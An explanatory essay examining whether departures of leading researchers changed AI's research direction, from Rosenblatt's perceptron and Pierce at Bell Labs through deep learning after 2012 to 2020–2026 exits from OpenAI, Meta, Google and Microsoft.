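AI has changed its main approach several times since the 1950s, and three of these changes have clear enough dates to check whether a departure caused them. Neural networks had lost most of their support before Frank Rosenblatt, their best-known champion, died in 1971. Bell Labs stopped working on speech recognition under John Pierce, a powerful executive, and resumed after he left. Deep learning became the main approach in machine learning after 2012, while most of the field's leaders stayed. Pierce's exit probably affected research at Bell Labs, but there is little sign that any departure changed the direction of the whole field.

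### Neural networks and the death of Frank Rosenblatt

Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, built the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy and Air Force. It had 400 light sensors and 512 intermediate units, and it learned to tell simple shapes apart. In its simplest form, a perceptron gives each input a numerical weight, adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. After a wrong output, it shifts the weights slightly toward producing the right one.

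The rival approach was symbolic AI, in which programmers write down knowledge as symbols and explicit rules. Two of its leaders at MIT, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, published *Perceptrons* in 1969, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do. The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the answer should be "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The perceptron then has to meet four conditions:

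- Neither input is on, so the answer is "no": 0 ≤ *t*
- Only the first is on, so the answer is "yes": *a* > *t*
- Only the second is on, so the answer is "yes": *b* > *t*
- Both are on, so the answer is "no": *a* + *b* ≤ *t*

If *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*. Because *t* is not negative, the sum is also greater than *t*, which contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

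One extra unit solves the problem. Suppose it comes on only when both inputs are on, and has a weight of −2, while the two inputs each have a weight of 1. The totals for the four cases are then 0, 1, 1 and 0, and a threshold of 0.5 separates them correctly. In 1969, however, researchers had no widely known way to train such intermediate units. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would prove "sterile", but they presented this as an intuitive judgement, without proof.

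*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) dates the controversy to the late 1950s and early 1960s, well before the publication of *Perceptrons*, the book that popular accounts say ended neural network research. Some researchers had also moved on before the book came out. In the mid-1960s, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute turned from neural networks to a robot that planned its actions with symbolic logic, and Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University applied its learning methods to signal processing. Rosenblatt had begun to study whether brain extracts could transfer learned behaviour from one rat to another.

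Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in July 1971, aged 43. Most of the decline had already happened by then, so his death cannot have caused it. His death may have slowed the recovery, because the field lost someone who could have answered the book and trained students. The dismissals in Nazi Germany suggest that students suffer most when a leading professor goes, but nobody has measured the effect in this case.

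Rosenblatt's death also did not bring many newcomers into neural networks, unlike the deaths of star biomedical researchers, which did bring newcomers into their fields. By 1971 his fame was hardly keeping anyone out. People stayed away because the work looked unpromising and had little funding.

The book's influence is harder to judge. Many people took its proofs to mean that neural networks in general had no future. Olazaran attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which had acquired its own funding system and authority structure and needed to justify them. Researchers closer to the subject interpreted the proofs in different ways, and the accepted history of the debate changed when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. The proofs themselves had not changed, so they cannot fully explain why people gave up on neural networks and later returned to them. Still, a sociologist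 of science is likely to look for institutional causes, and a respected book can seriously harm a field by giving funders a reason to reject proposals.

ARPA, the US defence research agency, spent much more on symbolic AI than the Navy spent on supporting Rosenblatt. Olazaran quotes Marvin Denicoff, who directed information sciences at the Office of Naval Research, on this difference, according to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*.

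Hardware was the other obstacle. A reader commenting on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy* points out that early computers saved money by sending every calculation through one small, reusable circuit. A neural network needs many connections, and a machine with a separate circuit for each would probably have been unaffordable. The network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest had about 650,000 artificial neurons, more than a thousand times as many as the middle layer of Rosenblatt's machine.

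Weak hardware and a lack of money therefore explain more of the decline than the book does, and the death explains very little. The revival did not depend on a departure either. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that can train intermediate units by working backwards from the errors in the output. Minsky and Papert were still active, and in 1988 they published an expanded edition of their book that repeated many of their doubts.

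### John Pierce and speech recognition

In speech recognition, the person who left, Pierce, was an opponent of the work. He was a senior research executive at Bell Labs, the laboratory of the telephone company AT&T. He had coined the word "transistor" and supervised the development of the first communications satellites (Liberman, 2010, *Fred Jelinek*). In 1966 a committee he chaired had persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation.

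In 1969 Pierce published a letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in the main American acoustics journal. He wrote of the field's fundraising that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour". He also made two more serious objections. First, people understand speech partly by guessing what the speaker is likely to say, so a machine that could type whatever it heard would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. Second, researchers built elaborate systems that taught them nothing definite, which made the work "an experience, not an experiment". In the letter's abstract, which appears on slides from IEEE (2021), Pierce suggested that people in the field should ask themselves why they were working in it.

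The engineer Sadaoki Furui, who began working on speech at the Japanese telephone company NTT in 1970, says that this judgement put a stop to speech recognition at Bell Labs for several years. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, adds that Fumitada Itakura, a visitor from NTT, restarted it. Accounts by people who took part make it possible to put the main events in order:

| Year | Bell Labs | Elsewhere |
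|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Pierce's letter appears and work stops | NTT has recently begun its own research |
| 1971 | Pierce leaves for the California Institute of Technology | IBM sets up a task force; ARPA starts a project |
| 1972 | | IBM starts a speech recognition group |
| About 1974 | Work resumes | |
| 1984 | | IBM recognises a 5,000-word vocabulary in roughly real time |
| 1986 | | ARPA, now called DARPA, starts a programme of shared tests |
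| 1992 | AT&T uses speech recognition in its telephone network | |

The date of 1974 comes from James Flanagan, who led the speech research at Bell Labs. In Speech Technology's *James L. Flanagan, Recipient of the 2005 IEEE Medal of Honor*, he was recalling events from 30 years earlier and said only "around 1974". A photograph in IEEE Spectrum's *Sultan of Sound* shows him in 1972 with a system that checked a speaker's identity by voice, so closely related work was under way before 1974.

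Pierce had the authority to block speech recognition work at Bell Labs, and it resumed within about three years of his departure. But his departure may not explain the return, because Itakura's visit had a separate origin. Flanagan had heard Itakura give a paper in Tokyo on how to transmit speech with less data, and proposed that Bell Labs and NTT exchange researchers. Itakura was the first to come from NTT, and during his two years at Bell Labs he worked on a system that took airline bookings by voice.

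Flanagan still met resistance after Pierce left. According to IEEE Spectrum, he pursued speech recognition without much support from his superiors, and a colleague recalled that he persisted "in spite of the skepticism and resistance he met". If Pierce had been the only obstacle, his exit should have brought more support. By 1974 there was another reason to return to speech recognition, since IBM and ARPA had both been working on it for at least two years. Pierce's exit probably made the return easier, but it also took Flanagan's persistence and perhaps outside competition.

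Pierce's effect on the rest of the field is less clear. Liberman writes that Pierce halted most speech recognition research in the United States, and that for about a decade most companies and academics either worked on very limited problems or stayed out. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009), a participant's account, fits this badly. ARPA set up its project in 1971 and funded Carnegie Mellon University and several other institutions. *Speech Understanding Research* (Walker, 1973), a report from one of them, covers work that began on 4 October 1971, about two years after Pierce's letter. Pierce did not stop the field, though he may well have discouraged companies from trying to recognise unrestricted speech.

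Frederick Jelinek recalled that IBM took up speech recognition because it feared computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones, and somebody suggested that recognizing speech would use a lot of computing power. When IBM's speech group began in 1972, only four of its members knew anything about speech. Jelinek, who became its head that summer, came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels.

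These outsiders treated speech recognition as a problem of probability. Their system looked for the sequence of words that was most likely given the recorded sound:

best *W* = the *W* that gives the highest P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

Here *A* is the sound and *W* is a possible sequence of words. P(*A* | *W*) is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and P(*W*) is the probability that someone would say those words. If the sound fits one sentence twice as well as another, but people say the other sentence ten times as often, the system scores the more common sentence five times as high.

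To estimate P(*W*) for ordinary English, the group counted how often each word followed the two words before it in a large collection of text. Many three-word sequences never appeared in the collection, so the group combined these counts with counts of pairs and single words. Pierce had argued that a machine would need a native speaker's knowledge of the language. The counts were a crude substitute for that knowledge, but they were good enough for many uses.

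A departure did affect who led this work. The group's first manager, Joe Raviv, left for a promotion in Israel, and IBM tried to hire Jonathan Allen of MIT before it offered Jelinek the job. Under Allen, the group might have taken another approach. The field would probably have found the statistical approach anyway, because James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, were also using it. Jelinek considered their system clearly the best in ARPA's project, though he is not a neutral judge, since he later persuaded IBM to hire them.

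Bell Labs learned about hidden Markov models from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government. Three Bell Labs researchers attended the institute's lectures on the models, which treat speech as the output of a series of unseen states. Two of them then lectured to their colleagues and drew more people into the work, according to ETHW's *The Hidden Markov Model*. Pierce's opposition and its aftermath had therefore delayed the laboratory by some years and perhaps lost it a chance to lead, but the field changed direction without Bell Labs.

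Some researchers changed their minds without anyone leaving. In the late 1970s Liberman suggested to Ken Church, who was writing a dissertation at MIT, that he add probabilities to a grammar. Church replied by quoting one of his professors, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." In the 1980s he became a leading advocate of statistical methods, and Liberman gives much of the credit to Jelinek and his allies. Church was young at the time, so his case doesn't show whether established scientists can change their minds as readily.

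### Deep learning after 2012

According to Furui, statistical methods dominated speech recognition from the 1980s until about 2010, when deep neural networks began to improve results considerably. The rest of machine learning turned to neural networks soon after Hinton and his students won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. A wave of departures by leading researchers does not explain this shift, since those who dropped out of the main conferences were mostly junior.

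Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, the two leading machine-learning conferences of the time, between 2003 and 2012. For each year up to 2022, they measured how closely a researcher's new papers resembled that person's earlier ones. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers with similar meanings had similar numbers. Because people usually have more old papers than new ones, they compared an equal number of each, drawing random samples 1,000 times and averaging the results. They called this average "persistence", which runs from 0 to 100. The typical score was about 41.

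They then compared persistence with citation rank, the percentage of papers from the same conference and year that a researcher's papers outranked. Before 2013 the two were unrelated. Afterwards, 10 more points of persistence was associated with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. This gap was close to zero until 2015 and then grew, which would make sense if deep learning took several years to displace other methods.

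Persistence had advantages too. After 2013, researchers who scored 10 points higher on persistence published about 0.28 more papers a year at these conferences. Weighting each paper by its citation rank, the more persistent researchers still produced more in total. Many people who kept to their old topics therefore had good reason to.

The measure also does not show whether someone took up deep learning. A researcher who left statistics for another unfashionable subject would count as adaptable, while someone who had worked on neural networks since the 1980s and carried on would count as persistent. The pioneers who carried on succeeded because the field moved towards them. Researchers whose earlier work was already close to deep learning published slightly more after 2013 than others and changed topics slightly less, though the difference in topic change was not statistically significant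 at the usual threshold.

### How strong the evidence is

The main estimate uses only 2,739 of the 5,359 researchers, because the others lacked the necessary run of papers at the two conferences. Someone who retired, failed to get papers accepted or joined a company that keeps its research private drops out of the data. Bao and colleagues tested how much this affects the estimate by adding back those who had dropped out, under different assumptions. The table shows the results of this test and two other checks.

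| Version of the estimate | Change in citation rank for 10 more points of persistence |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | −1.8 |
| Leavers keep their earlier citation rank | −1.9 |
| Leavers all have a rank of zero | +0.5, not statistically significant |
| Compared only with papers on the same topic | −1.2 |
| In 2022 alone | −2.8 |

The true effect is probably negative, because the assumption that every leaver had no impact is extreme and their earlier papers continued to attract citations. The comparison within topics suggests that the declining popularity of old subjects accounts for about a fifth of the penalty. Without this adjustment, the estimate was −1.5 in the data used for that check.

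The effect is small, however. The full model explains about 3% of the variation in citation rank, and persistence alone explains 0.4%. Persistence is therefore almost useless for predicting how well a particular researcher will do, although the low figure does not make the estimate wrong, because citations depend on many things. Bao and colleagues also matched 926 pairs of researchers who had similar records before 2013 but later differed in how much they changed topics. The more persistent researchers ranked only about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

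A higher citation rank one year went with a slightly lower rank the next, which seems to show that successful researchers lost their lead. Much or all of this may come from the method, because the model compares each person's results with that person's own average. If someone has two scores, 70 and 30, the average is 50, so one score must be above it and the other below, even if both are pure luck. The effect is weaker with more years. If scores were random, the model would produce a coefficient of about −0.1 with ten scores per person and about −0.25 with four. The actual estimate is −0.08, and the data contain an average of four scores per person.

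Bao and colleagues acknowledge this bias. It has little effect on their main finding, because the penalty for persistence is about the same (1.6 points) in a model without the previous year's rank.

Their claim that successful researchers were slower to adapt is weaker than it sounds. One additional paper in the previous year was associated with 3.2 more points of persistence, but moving from the lowest citation rank to the highest was associated with only 1.5 more. The finding is therefore mainly about people who publish a lot. It also compares each researcher with themselves in other years, so it does not show that eminent researchers changed less than obscure ones. And it combines the years before and after 2013, so it may describe ordinary careers as much as the response to deep learning.

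Part of it may be automatic, because after a productive year recent papers make up a larger share of a researcher's record, and people's next papers usually resemble their recent ones.

The same limits apply to the result for teams. Researchers who wrote with frequent past co-authors changed their topics less, and their papers had lower citation ranks. Those who kept publishing after 2013 increasingly worked with new co-authors. This fits the idea that established teams find it harder to change, but researchers who want to try something new may also look for new co-authors first.

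### How the challengers got round the incumbents

The deep-learning researchers did not have to wait for their opponents to leave, partly because they could get money and recognition elsewhere. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a programme on neural computation led by Hinton. It brought together researchers from several countries, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, when most of the field had little interest in neural networks. Rosenblatt had no comparable alternative when American funders lost interest in his work. The programme may have kept the group together until its results improved, although its members were established academics who might have found other support.

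LeCun, Bengio and others founded their own conference, ICLR, in 2013. According to Bao and colleagues, the pioneers of deep learning felt they needed to separate from the wider machine-learning community, although many of the founders had been important contributors to ICML and NeurIPS. Over the next decade the topics of the three conferences became more alike, and the subjects most distinctive of ICLR became more common at the other two.

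ICLR may have sped up this change, but it cannot have started it, because the ImageNet contest victory came first. The older conferences did not shut deep learning out either, since NeurIPS published the paper on the winning network in 2012.

The contest probably mattered most, because it let people who disagreed about methods agree on a result. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues had assembled a huge collection of labelled photographs, and entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. Each system made five guesses about every photograph in a separate test set. All five of the neural network's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The network's creators had trained it in about a week on two graphics processors made for video games, so other groups could afford to try the method.

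Speech researchers had found a similar way to settle arguments. In 1986, Charles Wayne started a speech programme at DARPA that gave every group the same training and test material and scored their results with the same automatic method. According to Liberman, many researchers complained at first that the frequent tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten. But the tests addressed Pierce's complaint that nobody was learning anything definite, made it easier for newcomers to enter the field, and gave funders evidence of steady progress.

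Shared tests make a field depend less on its leaders' opinions, but someone still has to choose the task, and an approach that needs 20 more years of hardware improvements will do badly until then. If a contest like ImageNet had existed in 1969, it would probably have further strengthened the case against the perceptron.

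## Departures from the leading AI companies, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, well-known researchers have left OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft, and many of them have founded companies. When their old employers changed direction, they had usually begun to do so before the researchers left. The researchers mostly kept their existing research agendas, and at least three raised a billion dollars or more to pursue them in less than a year.

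### The founders of Anthropic

In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with several colleagues. They founded Anthropic the following year. Its founders included Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown, who were each first author of a 2020 OpenAI paper that did much to persuade the field to scale up its models. Kaplan's "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" showed that a language model's errors fall steadily as the model, its data and its computing power grow. Brown's "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" introduced GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model.

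OpenAI had committed itself to scaling before these people left, and it kept scaling afterwards. Anthropic took the same approach, with more emphasis on safety research. The two companies released GPT-4 and the first Claude model in the same month, March 2023. This suggests that scaling at OpenAI did not depend on the group that left. The company still had other believers in scaling and a large investment from Microsoft.

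The exit therefore left two companies working on the same approach. In the biomedical subfields, newcomers brought in ideas from other literature after a star scientist died. Here, insiders set up a second organisation with the ideas they had developed at the first, and a departure of this kind can strengthen a paradigm.

Amodei's departure is also the only recent case more than five years old, which is about how long changes took to build up after leading biomedical researchers died. Even so, nobody can say how much less scaling there would have been if he had stayed, because Google and others were also training large language models.

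### Ilya Sutskever and the Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, left in May 2024. He had been an early supporter of scaling. In July 2023, he and Jan Leike began leading the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that month.

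Leike resigned in the same week as Sutskever, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power in the preceding months, and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". If he was right, the team's research agenda was losing support within the company before its leaders left. Their exit may still have ended it, since nobody else was as well placed to argue for the team's share of computing power.

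The agenda continued because Leike joined Anthropic and kept working on it there. OpenAI promoted Jakub Pachocki, who had led the development of GPT-4, to chief scientist and went on building larger and more capable models.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. By September the company had raised $1 billion, though it had no product and did not plan to sell one soon. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and argued that AI was returning to an age of research, in which new ideas would matter more than size. Sutskever, an early champion of scaling, had evidently revised his view of it in mid-career, contrary to Planck's remark. He did not abandon deep learning, however, and by the end of 2025 his company had not released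 a model that outsiders could use to judge the new direction.

### Yann LeCun and Meta

Yann LeCun disagreed with Meta long before he left. He set up its AI research laboratory in 2013 and was its chief AI scientist until November 2025, when he told its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he was leaving (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In 2022 he published a paper arguing that intelligent machines need a world model, a system that predicts the consequences of actions. He thinks large language models are useful but will not lead to human-level intelligence.

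Meta had chosen a different direction from LeCun's before he left. It released its first Llama language model in early 2023. In June 2025 it invested more than $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence division. That October it cut about 600 jobs in AI, some of them in the laboratory LeCun had founded. Meta has continued to build large language models since he left.

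LeCun's case shows the difference between reputation and control. He was a dominant researcher by almost any citation-based definition, but from 2018 he held a senior title without managing the laboratory day to day. Meta spent heavily on language models despite his opposition, and his exit changed its agenda much less than one would expect from his fame alone.

Yann LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Michael Rabbat, who had worked with him at Meta, became its vice-president for world models. LeCun kept some ties to Meta, which he announced would be a partner of the company.

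IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the calculation behind LeCun's best-known argument against relying on text. A typical large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves.

| | Calculation | Total |
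|---|---|---|
| Language model | 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes | 60–90 terabytes |
| Four-year-old child | 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes | 115 terabytes |

LeCun concludes that text alone can never produce human-level AI, because a small child has already taken in as much data by looking at the world as the largest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. He rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes.

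The arithmetic is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. An hour of looking at a kitchen wall produces gigabytes of nearly identical images, while one sentence in a textbook can sum up years of experiments. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still learn to reason, although they do learn about the physical world through touch and movement. The calculation also applies only to models trained on text, and many leading models now also train on images and sound.

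In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) also reports his view that language models excel at programming and mathematics because sequences there are fairly predictable, while most of the physical world is much harder to predict. He therefore disagrees with the rest of the industry mostly about whether success with symbols will extend to physical tasks.

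### How world models work

The idea of a world model comes from psychology. In 1943, Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. For example, someone who sees a glass near the edge of a table can predict that bumping it could knock it to the floor.

AI researchers use the term "world model" loosely. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that it has come to stand for everything current AI systems lack, according to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese survey of the field (蒋, 2026). The same survey describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi journeys. The model gave plausible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, which suggests it had learned typical sequences of turns without learning a map. It was trained only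 on directions, so the result is weak evidence about today's much larger and more varied models.

Developers can build a world model in two main ways. A generative model predicts the next camera image pixel by pixel. LeCun's approach, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts only a summary of that image, as a list of numbers. The summary can leave out details that are impossible to predict and don't matter, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

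In a simple version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖P(E(*x*), *a*) − E(*x*′)‖² + λ·R

- *x* is the current image, *a* is an action, and *x*′ is the image that follows the action.
- E is the encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers.
- P is the predictor, which uses the current list and the action to predict the next list. The first term is the squared distance between its prediction and the correct list.
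- R is a penalty that grows when the encoder gives nearly the same numbers to every image, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Without the penalty, the encoder could turn every image into a list of zeros and the predictor could always predict zeros. The error would be zero, but the lists would not distinguish a whole glass from a broken one. Researchers call this collapse, and preventing it has been one of the main difficulties with the approach. In March 2026, Lucas Maes, LeCun, Randall Balestriero and two colleagues published LeWorldModel, which prevents collapse by pushing the lists towards a bell-shaped distribution.

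A robot can use a trained model to plan. Suppose it has to put a cup on a shelf and has a picture of the cup in the right place. It encodes that picture, uses the predictor to try out many sequences of movements, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the encoded picture. It doesn't need words or a full picture of each intermediate step.

### What AMI Labs and related research have produced

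AMI Labs has not announced a product. In September 2026, Rabbat told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The company has worked with partners to explore uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Its research is hard to separate from LeCun's academic work, because he is also a professor at New York University and publishes with people at other universities.

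The research results so far are mixed. In late May 2026, according to Tech Times, people close to LeCun posted papers that included a mathematical proof about JEPA's training target and evidence that current models are still brittle. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) identifies a "velocity blind spot" in JEPA world models. Velocity is hard for any system that works from still images, since a photograph of a ball in mid-air does not show which way it is moving.

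The best evidence for predicting summaries instead of pixels comes from *LaLa-World* (2026), which compares the two kinds of world model under matched conditions. Its developers believe this is the first such comparison for planning. They gave their own model and a generative one, RAEv2, the same image encoder, training data and language instructions. LaLa-World planned better and took fewer resources to train. It also planned 2.9 times as fast as RAEv2 when RAEv2 produced each image in one step, and 13.9 times as fast when RAEv2 used five. LaLa-World's developers ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing. The comparison also doesn't settle the larger dispute over world models and large language models, because it tested only world models.

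LeCun and Balestriero addressed that dispute in a paper posted on 29 October 2026. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d’un LLM* (2026), they report that a small model with suitable training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. 网易 went much further in its headline, *LeCun证明了：规模从未起作用，下一token路线效率低* (2026), claiming that LeCun had proved that scale never worked.

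The headline does not follow from the result. If the two models differed in training data as well as size, the small one may have won because of its data. A fair test of scale would train small and large versions of the same model on the same data. How good a model's "picture of the world" looks also depends on what the researchers measure, and a model can score well on that measure without being able to write a program or run a robot. LeCun has a billion-dollar company built on the same idea, which is another reason to wait for others to repeat the experiment.

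Even if the result holds up, it might not lead AI away from scaling. LeCun objects mainly to language models, while scaling can improve many kinds of models. *LaLa-World* is subtitled "Scaling Latent World Models with Natural Language Actions", so some researchers are already trying to make LeCun's kind of model bigger. If they succeed, the field could change its approach to learning and still spend most of its money on chips and data.

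Interest in JEPA seems to be growing. *JEPA Dots* (2026), a November paper on robot control, cites at least seven other models with JEPA in their names, at least three of them from August and September 2026. A paper on JEPA will tend to cite others like it, so these citations show that the subfield is active, but not how large it is or whether LeCun's exit made it grow.

World models were also attracting money and people before LeCun left. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs in April 2024, 19 months before his departure, and Google DeepMind had its own programme. Others came to world models from language models, including the computer scientist Louis Castricato, who began to feel that he was reaching a dead end in his eighth year of language-model research, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). LeCun's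 billion dollars and his reputation have probably drawn more people into the subfield, but it would have grown even if he had stayed.

### Google's losses in 2026

David Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 and founded Ineffable Intelligence. He had led the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and had argued in a 2025 essay with Richard Sutton that AI should learn mainly from its own trial and error instead of human text. Google DeepMind had worked on trial-and-error learning for more than a decade, and the leading companies now use it to train language models, so his departure does not by itself indicate a change in Google's agenda.

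Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left Google in the same week of June 2026, one for OpenAI and the other for Anthropic. Shazeer, who had left Google twice before, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

After a researcher leaves, a company can adopt their agenda for unrelated reasons, as Google did after Shazeer's previous exit. He left in 2021, after Google had declined to release a chatbot he had helped build, and co-founded Character.AI, which let people talk to chatbots with different personalities. Google released a chatbot in 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT proved popular, and brought Shazeer back in 2024 in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Shazeer had wanted Google to release chatbots and a competitor forced it to, so comparing the company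 in 2021 and 2023 would give the false impression that his exit had cleared the way for them.

On his return, Shazeer became one of three technical leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. The other two, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left on 5 August, so Gemini had lost all three in about two months. Google's announcement named only Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, who had built much of the company's computing infrastructure with Dean. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that the website of Dean and Ghemawat's new company, Discovery Loop, also listed Vinyals and Quoc Le as founders.

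This should be a hard test of the idea that leaders keep a research agenda from changing. On the same day, Demis Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had spent 13 years at DeepMind and started its deep-learning team, became responsible for the next generation of models, Gemini 4.

Google had released Gemini 4 models by late October, so the departures did not stop the programme. But such models take many months to develop, so the people who left must have made many of the decisions behind Gemini 4. A change under Kavukcuoglu would be more likely to appear in later models. It will be hard to tell whether his preferences or competitive pressure caused it, because OpenAI and Anthropic had overtaken Google before August, according to 华尔街见闻's *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4*.

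Investors seem to have thought the changes mattered. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5% during the day and closed 4% lower, according to 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026). But investors were reacting to both Dean's exit and Hassabis's new role, and a share price reflects expected profits. It can fall because investors expect a company to fall behind its rivals, even if they think it will keep doing the same kind of research.

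Discovery Loop aims to automate the research cycle. Its system would propose a hypothesis, design an experiment, obtain the computing power to run it, analyse the results and start again. The founders registered the company as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. Dean took a close-knit group with him. He had worked with Ghemawat for nearly 30 years and had recruited Vinyals to Google in 2013. The studies of inventors suggest that breaking up such a team harms its members' work, so the founders may gain a good deal by staying together. Their former colleagues, however, lose four experienced collaborators at once.

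It is less clear that the founders have taken a different research agenda with them. Other AI companies are also trying to automate research, and Google plans to collaborate with Discovery Loop on research in addition to investing in it and providing cloud services. Constantin reports that the idea came together only weeks before the announcement, when the company had no employees or office. Four months later it had $1.2 billion, which is strong evidence of the founders' reputations but not yet of their results.

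### The end of AI Frontiers

Microsoft's AI Frontiers group is the best-documented case of a change in research agenda leading to a departure, rather than the other way around. John Langford's account of the reorganisation gives one side, but the change can be dated independently from Microsoft's documents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Microsoft Research founds AI Frontiers |
| March 2024 | Mustafa Suleyman joins Microsoft to lead its consumer AI division, Microsoft AI |
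| November 2025 | Microsoft AI launches a "superintelligence" team |
| March 2026 | Satya Nadella, the chief executive, confirms that Suleyman will concentrate on building models |
| Early September 2026 | AI Frontiers moves into Microsoft AI |
| 14 September 2026 | Microsoft states that the group's work will continue |
| By 6 November 2026 | Langford has left |

The change began when limits in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI ended, ten months before the reorganisation and about a year before Langford's post. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) explains that the contract had prevented Microsoft from pursuing human-level AI by itself and had limited the size of the models it could train. Without these limits, Microsoft had a reason to concentrate people and chips on large models of its own.

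After ChatGPT appeared, Langford and others at Microsoft Research concluded that a researcher working alone could no longer test an idea quickly or convincingly enough, so they organised a larger group, AI Frontiers. Most of the group's work was on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, but Langford and several colleagues in New York were looking for better ways to train models. Computing power was often very scarce.

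One result was the Full Bandwidth Transformer, which feeds a model's intermediate results back into it. In the researchers' tests, models with a billion parameters matched or nearly matched standard ones trained on about 50% more text, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). If each token cost the same to process, this would cut the training cost by about a third. But the largest models are hundreds of times bigger, and many techniques that improve small models help large ones less.

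Langford describes the philosophy of Microsoft AI's leaders as "scaling, and aggressively not research". These leaders came from Inflection, the start-up Suleyman led before joining Microsoft. Langford writes that he could not get anyone at Microsoft AI to consider new methods seriously, and that he decided against returning to Microsoft Research partly because its work would have little chance of reaching a product.

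Microsoft has not answered him directly, but its own statements differ from his account. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, from March 2026, Nadella wrote that the company wanted to achieve "the next set of research breakthroughs" as well as models useful to businesses. On the group's web page, updated on 14 September, Microsoft promised that the group's research on agents and models would continue inside Microsoft AI, and listed Ece Kamar as its director. The page predates Langford's post by almost eight weeks, so it cannot show what the group did after its founders began to leave.

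These accounts are partly compatible. Microsoft AI may have kept the work on agents, which it could use in products, and dropped the search for new training methods. In July, before the move, Microsoft Research (2024) described the group's mission almost entirely in terms of agents, so a reader of its web page might not notice that anything had ended, though Langford, who worked on training methods, would. The two sides may also mean different things by "research", since a team that improves training data can reasonably say that it does research.

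Peter Lee, a former head of Microsoft Research, announced his departure in the same weeks (Stiffler, 2026, *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*). Here too, Microsoft had turned to large models of its own before the announcement.

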